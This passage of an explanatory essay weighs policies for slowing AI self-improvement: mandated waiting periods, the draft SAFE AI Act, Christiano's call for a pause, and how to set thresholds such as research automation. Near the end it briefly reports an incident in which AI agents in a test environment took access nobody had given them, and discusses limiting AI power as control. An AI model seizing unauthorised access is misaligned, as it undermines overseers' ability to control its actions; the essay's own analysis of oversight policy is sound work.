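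In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for a law that would do this. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without people intervening or understanding what it does. Under his proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

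Research would continue during the wait, with people and older models doing the work, so the total delay is smaller than it sounds. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate it:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

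The longer wait would add roughly one and a half to three months between the two milestones, and even that assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they come from the same forecasting model whose predictions moved so much during 2026. They are still useful for comparing policies. For example, delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to the forecasting model.

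In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer of 14 days wholly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's plan is like slowing down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but sees some value in practising the method before it becomes law.

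The draft SAFE AI Act could go much further. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them. The agency could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Such a limit could lengthen the interval by years, whereas a waiting period adds months. If ASI needs a thousand times as much effective compute as the first AGI, a limit of tenfold growth a year would make the interval at least three years, however good AI becomes at research. The limit would be hard to enforce because estimates of how fast software improves differ widely. The bill has only one Republican sponsor, and it was still a discussion draft in early December.

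The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. Two rival bills would do less to keep the interval from getting shorter. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Rules that cover only release would leave a laboratory free to use an unreleased model for its own research, which is the use that shortens the interval most.

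### Christiano's call for a pause

Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He wants developers to stop improving the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until their security and alignment work is ready. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go ahead as fast as they can.

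He sees the risk of theft or leaks as a reason to pause now, before there is a system to steal, instead of waiting for human-level AI. If a laboratory built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety, he thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal or leak the system or the methods for building it.

The risk of theft is a reason to pause early, but a later pause has the advantage that AI can help with safety research. Suppose a one-year pause produces one year of safety progress now, or two years of progress if it happens later. If there is a 60% chance that a theft makes the later pause useless, it produces only 0.8 years of progress on average, so pausing now is better. With good enough security, pausing later would be better. Better security is therefore valuable to people on either side of this argument.

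Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that AI can be built safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. As noted in the Stanford HAI discussion, competition between companies and between the US and China makes a simple pause hard to imagine.

Lifland agrees that China is a problem for a purely American pause, because he wants many years of delay and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would have the US pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the US is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American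 models to learn from and worse methods to steal. That would make a short American pause less risky, but Chinese companies also do their own research, so such a pause couldn't replace an agreement.

Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, he argued that if developers paused now, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake. An early pause could lose public support before the danger was obvious, and might be harder to repeat. Patel, who hosted the debate, said both men thought the US should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

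### Deciding when a threshold has been reached

Amodei's waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so someone has to decide what counts as significant. A company could avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps, since ten improvements of 7% nearly double a model's performance. Lifland thinks regulators will have to make contested judgements about which models to block, because so little is known about measuring the risks, but he would rather have a government make them than the companies. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would partly replace judgements about capability with a count of chips.

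A threshold based on harm is no easier to apply. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Nobody can measure that harm before a release, so officials and the company would have to argue about forecasts. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

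AGI is an even worse threshold. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring that it had achieved AGI. The companies have since replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, according to the newsletter writer natlikethat in *Why there is no AGI*. A date is a clearer threshold because the companies can't disagree about whether it has arrived.

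Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that policymakers should not treat AGI as a milestone. A nuclear explosion was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because it was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They don't expect AGI to be unmistakable or to change the world immediately. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw only marginal improvements.

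They find a flaw in each way of defining AGI. If AGI means outperforming people at most valuable work, whether an AI qualifies depends partly on what people allow it to do. For instance, no AI can do the whole job of a medical researcher if the law forbids it to run large experiments on patients. A definition based on humanlike understanding is hard to check because nobody can easily observe what goes on inside a model. A definition based on test scores encourages developers to build AI that passes the tests without being useful elsewhere.

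Narayanan and Kapoor also separate an AI's capability from its power, meaning what its surroundings let it do. They think people can keep even very capable AI under control by choosing not to give it much power, so no level of capability is a point of no return. The Hugging Face incident is a problem for this argument because the agents took access that nobody had chosen to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI should have built a more secure test environment. But as AI gets better at breaking into computers, limiting its power becomes harder, so capability and power are not as separate as they suggest.

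Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that a government would learn very little about what to do from a company's announcement of AGI. But governments have other signs to watch for. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of recursive self-improvement, and they note that AGI could exist while AI was still far from improving itself, or the other way round. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how much AI research is done by AI. They call this a relatively modest measure that could greatly improve forecasts of AI progress and perhaps help to steer it.

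A government could therefore tie its rules to research automation instead of AGI. By late 2026 it would have had rough figures to use, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads and METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up. Kapoor and colleagues plan to add another kind of evidence by regularly giving new models open-ended research projects.

Officials would still have to choose a threshold, and nobody knows whether the risky point is when AI leads half of the research or 95% of it. But the figures change gradually, so officials could tighten the rules in stages instead of waiting for one declaration. The figures would be comparable only if every laboratory measured the same things. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could collect them. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, and Anthropic has already begun to work with them.
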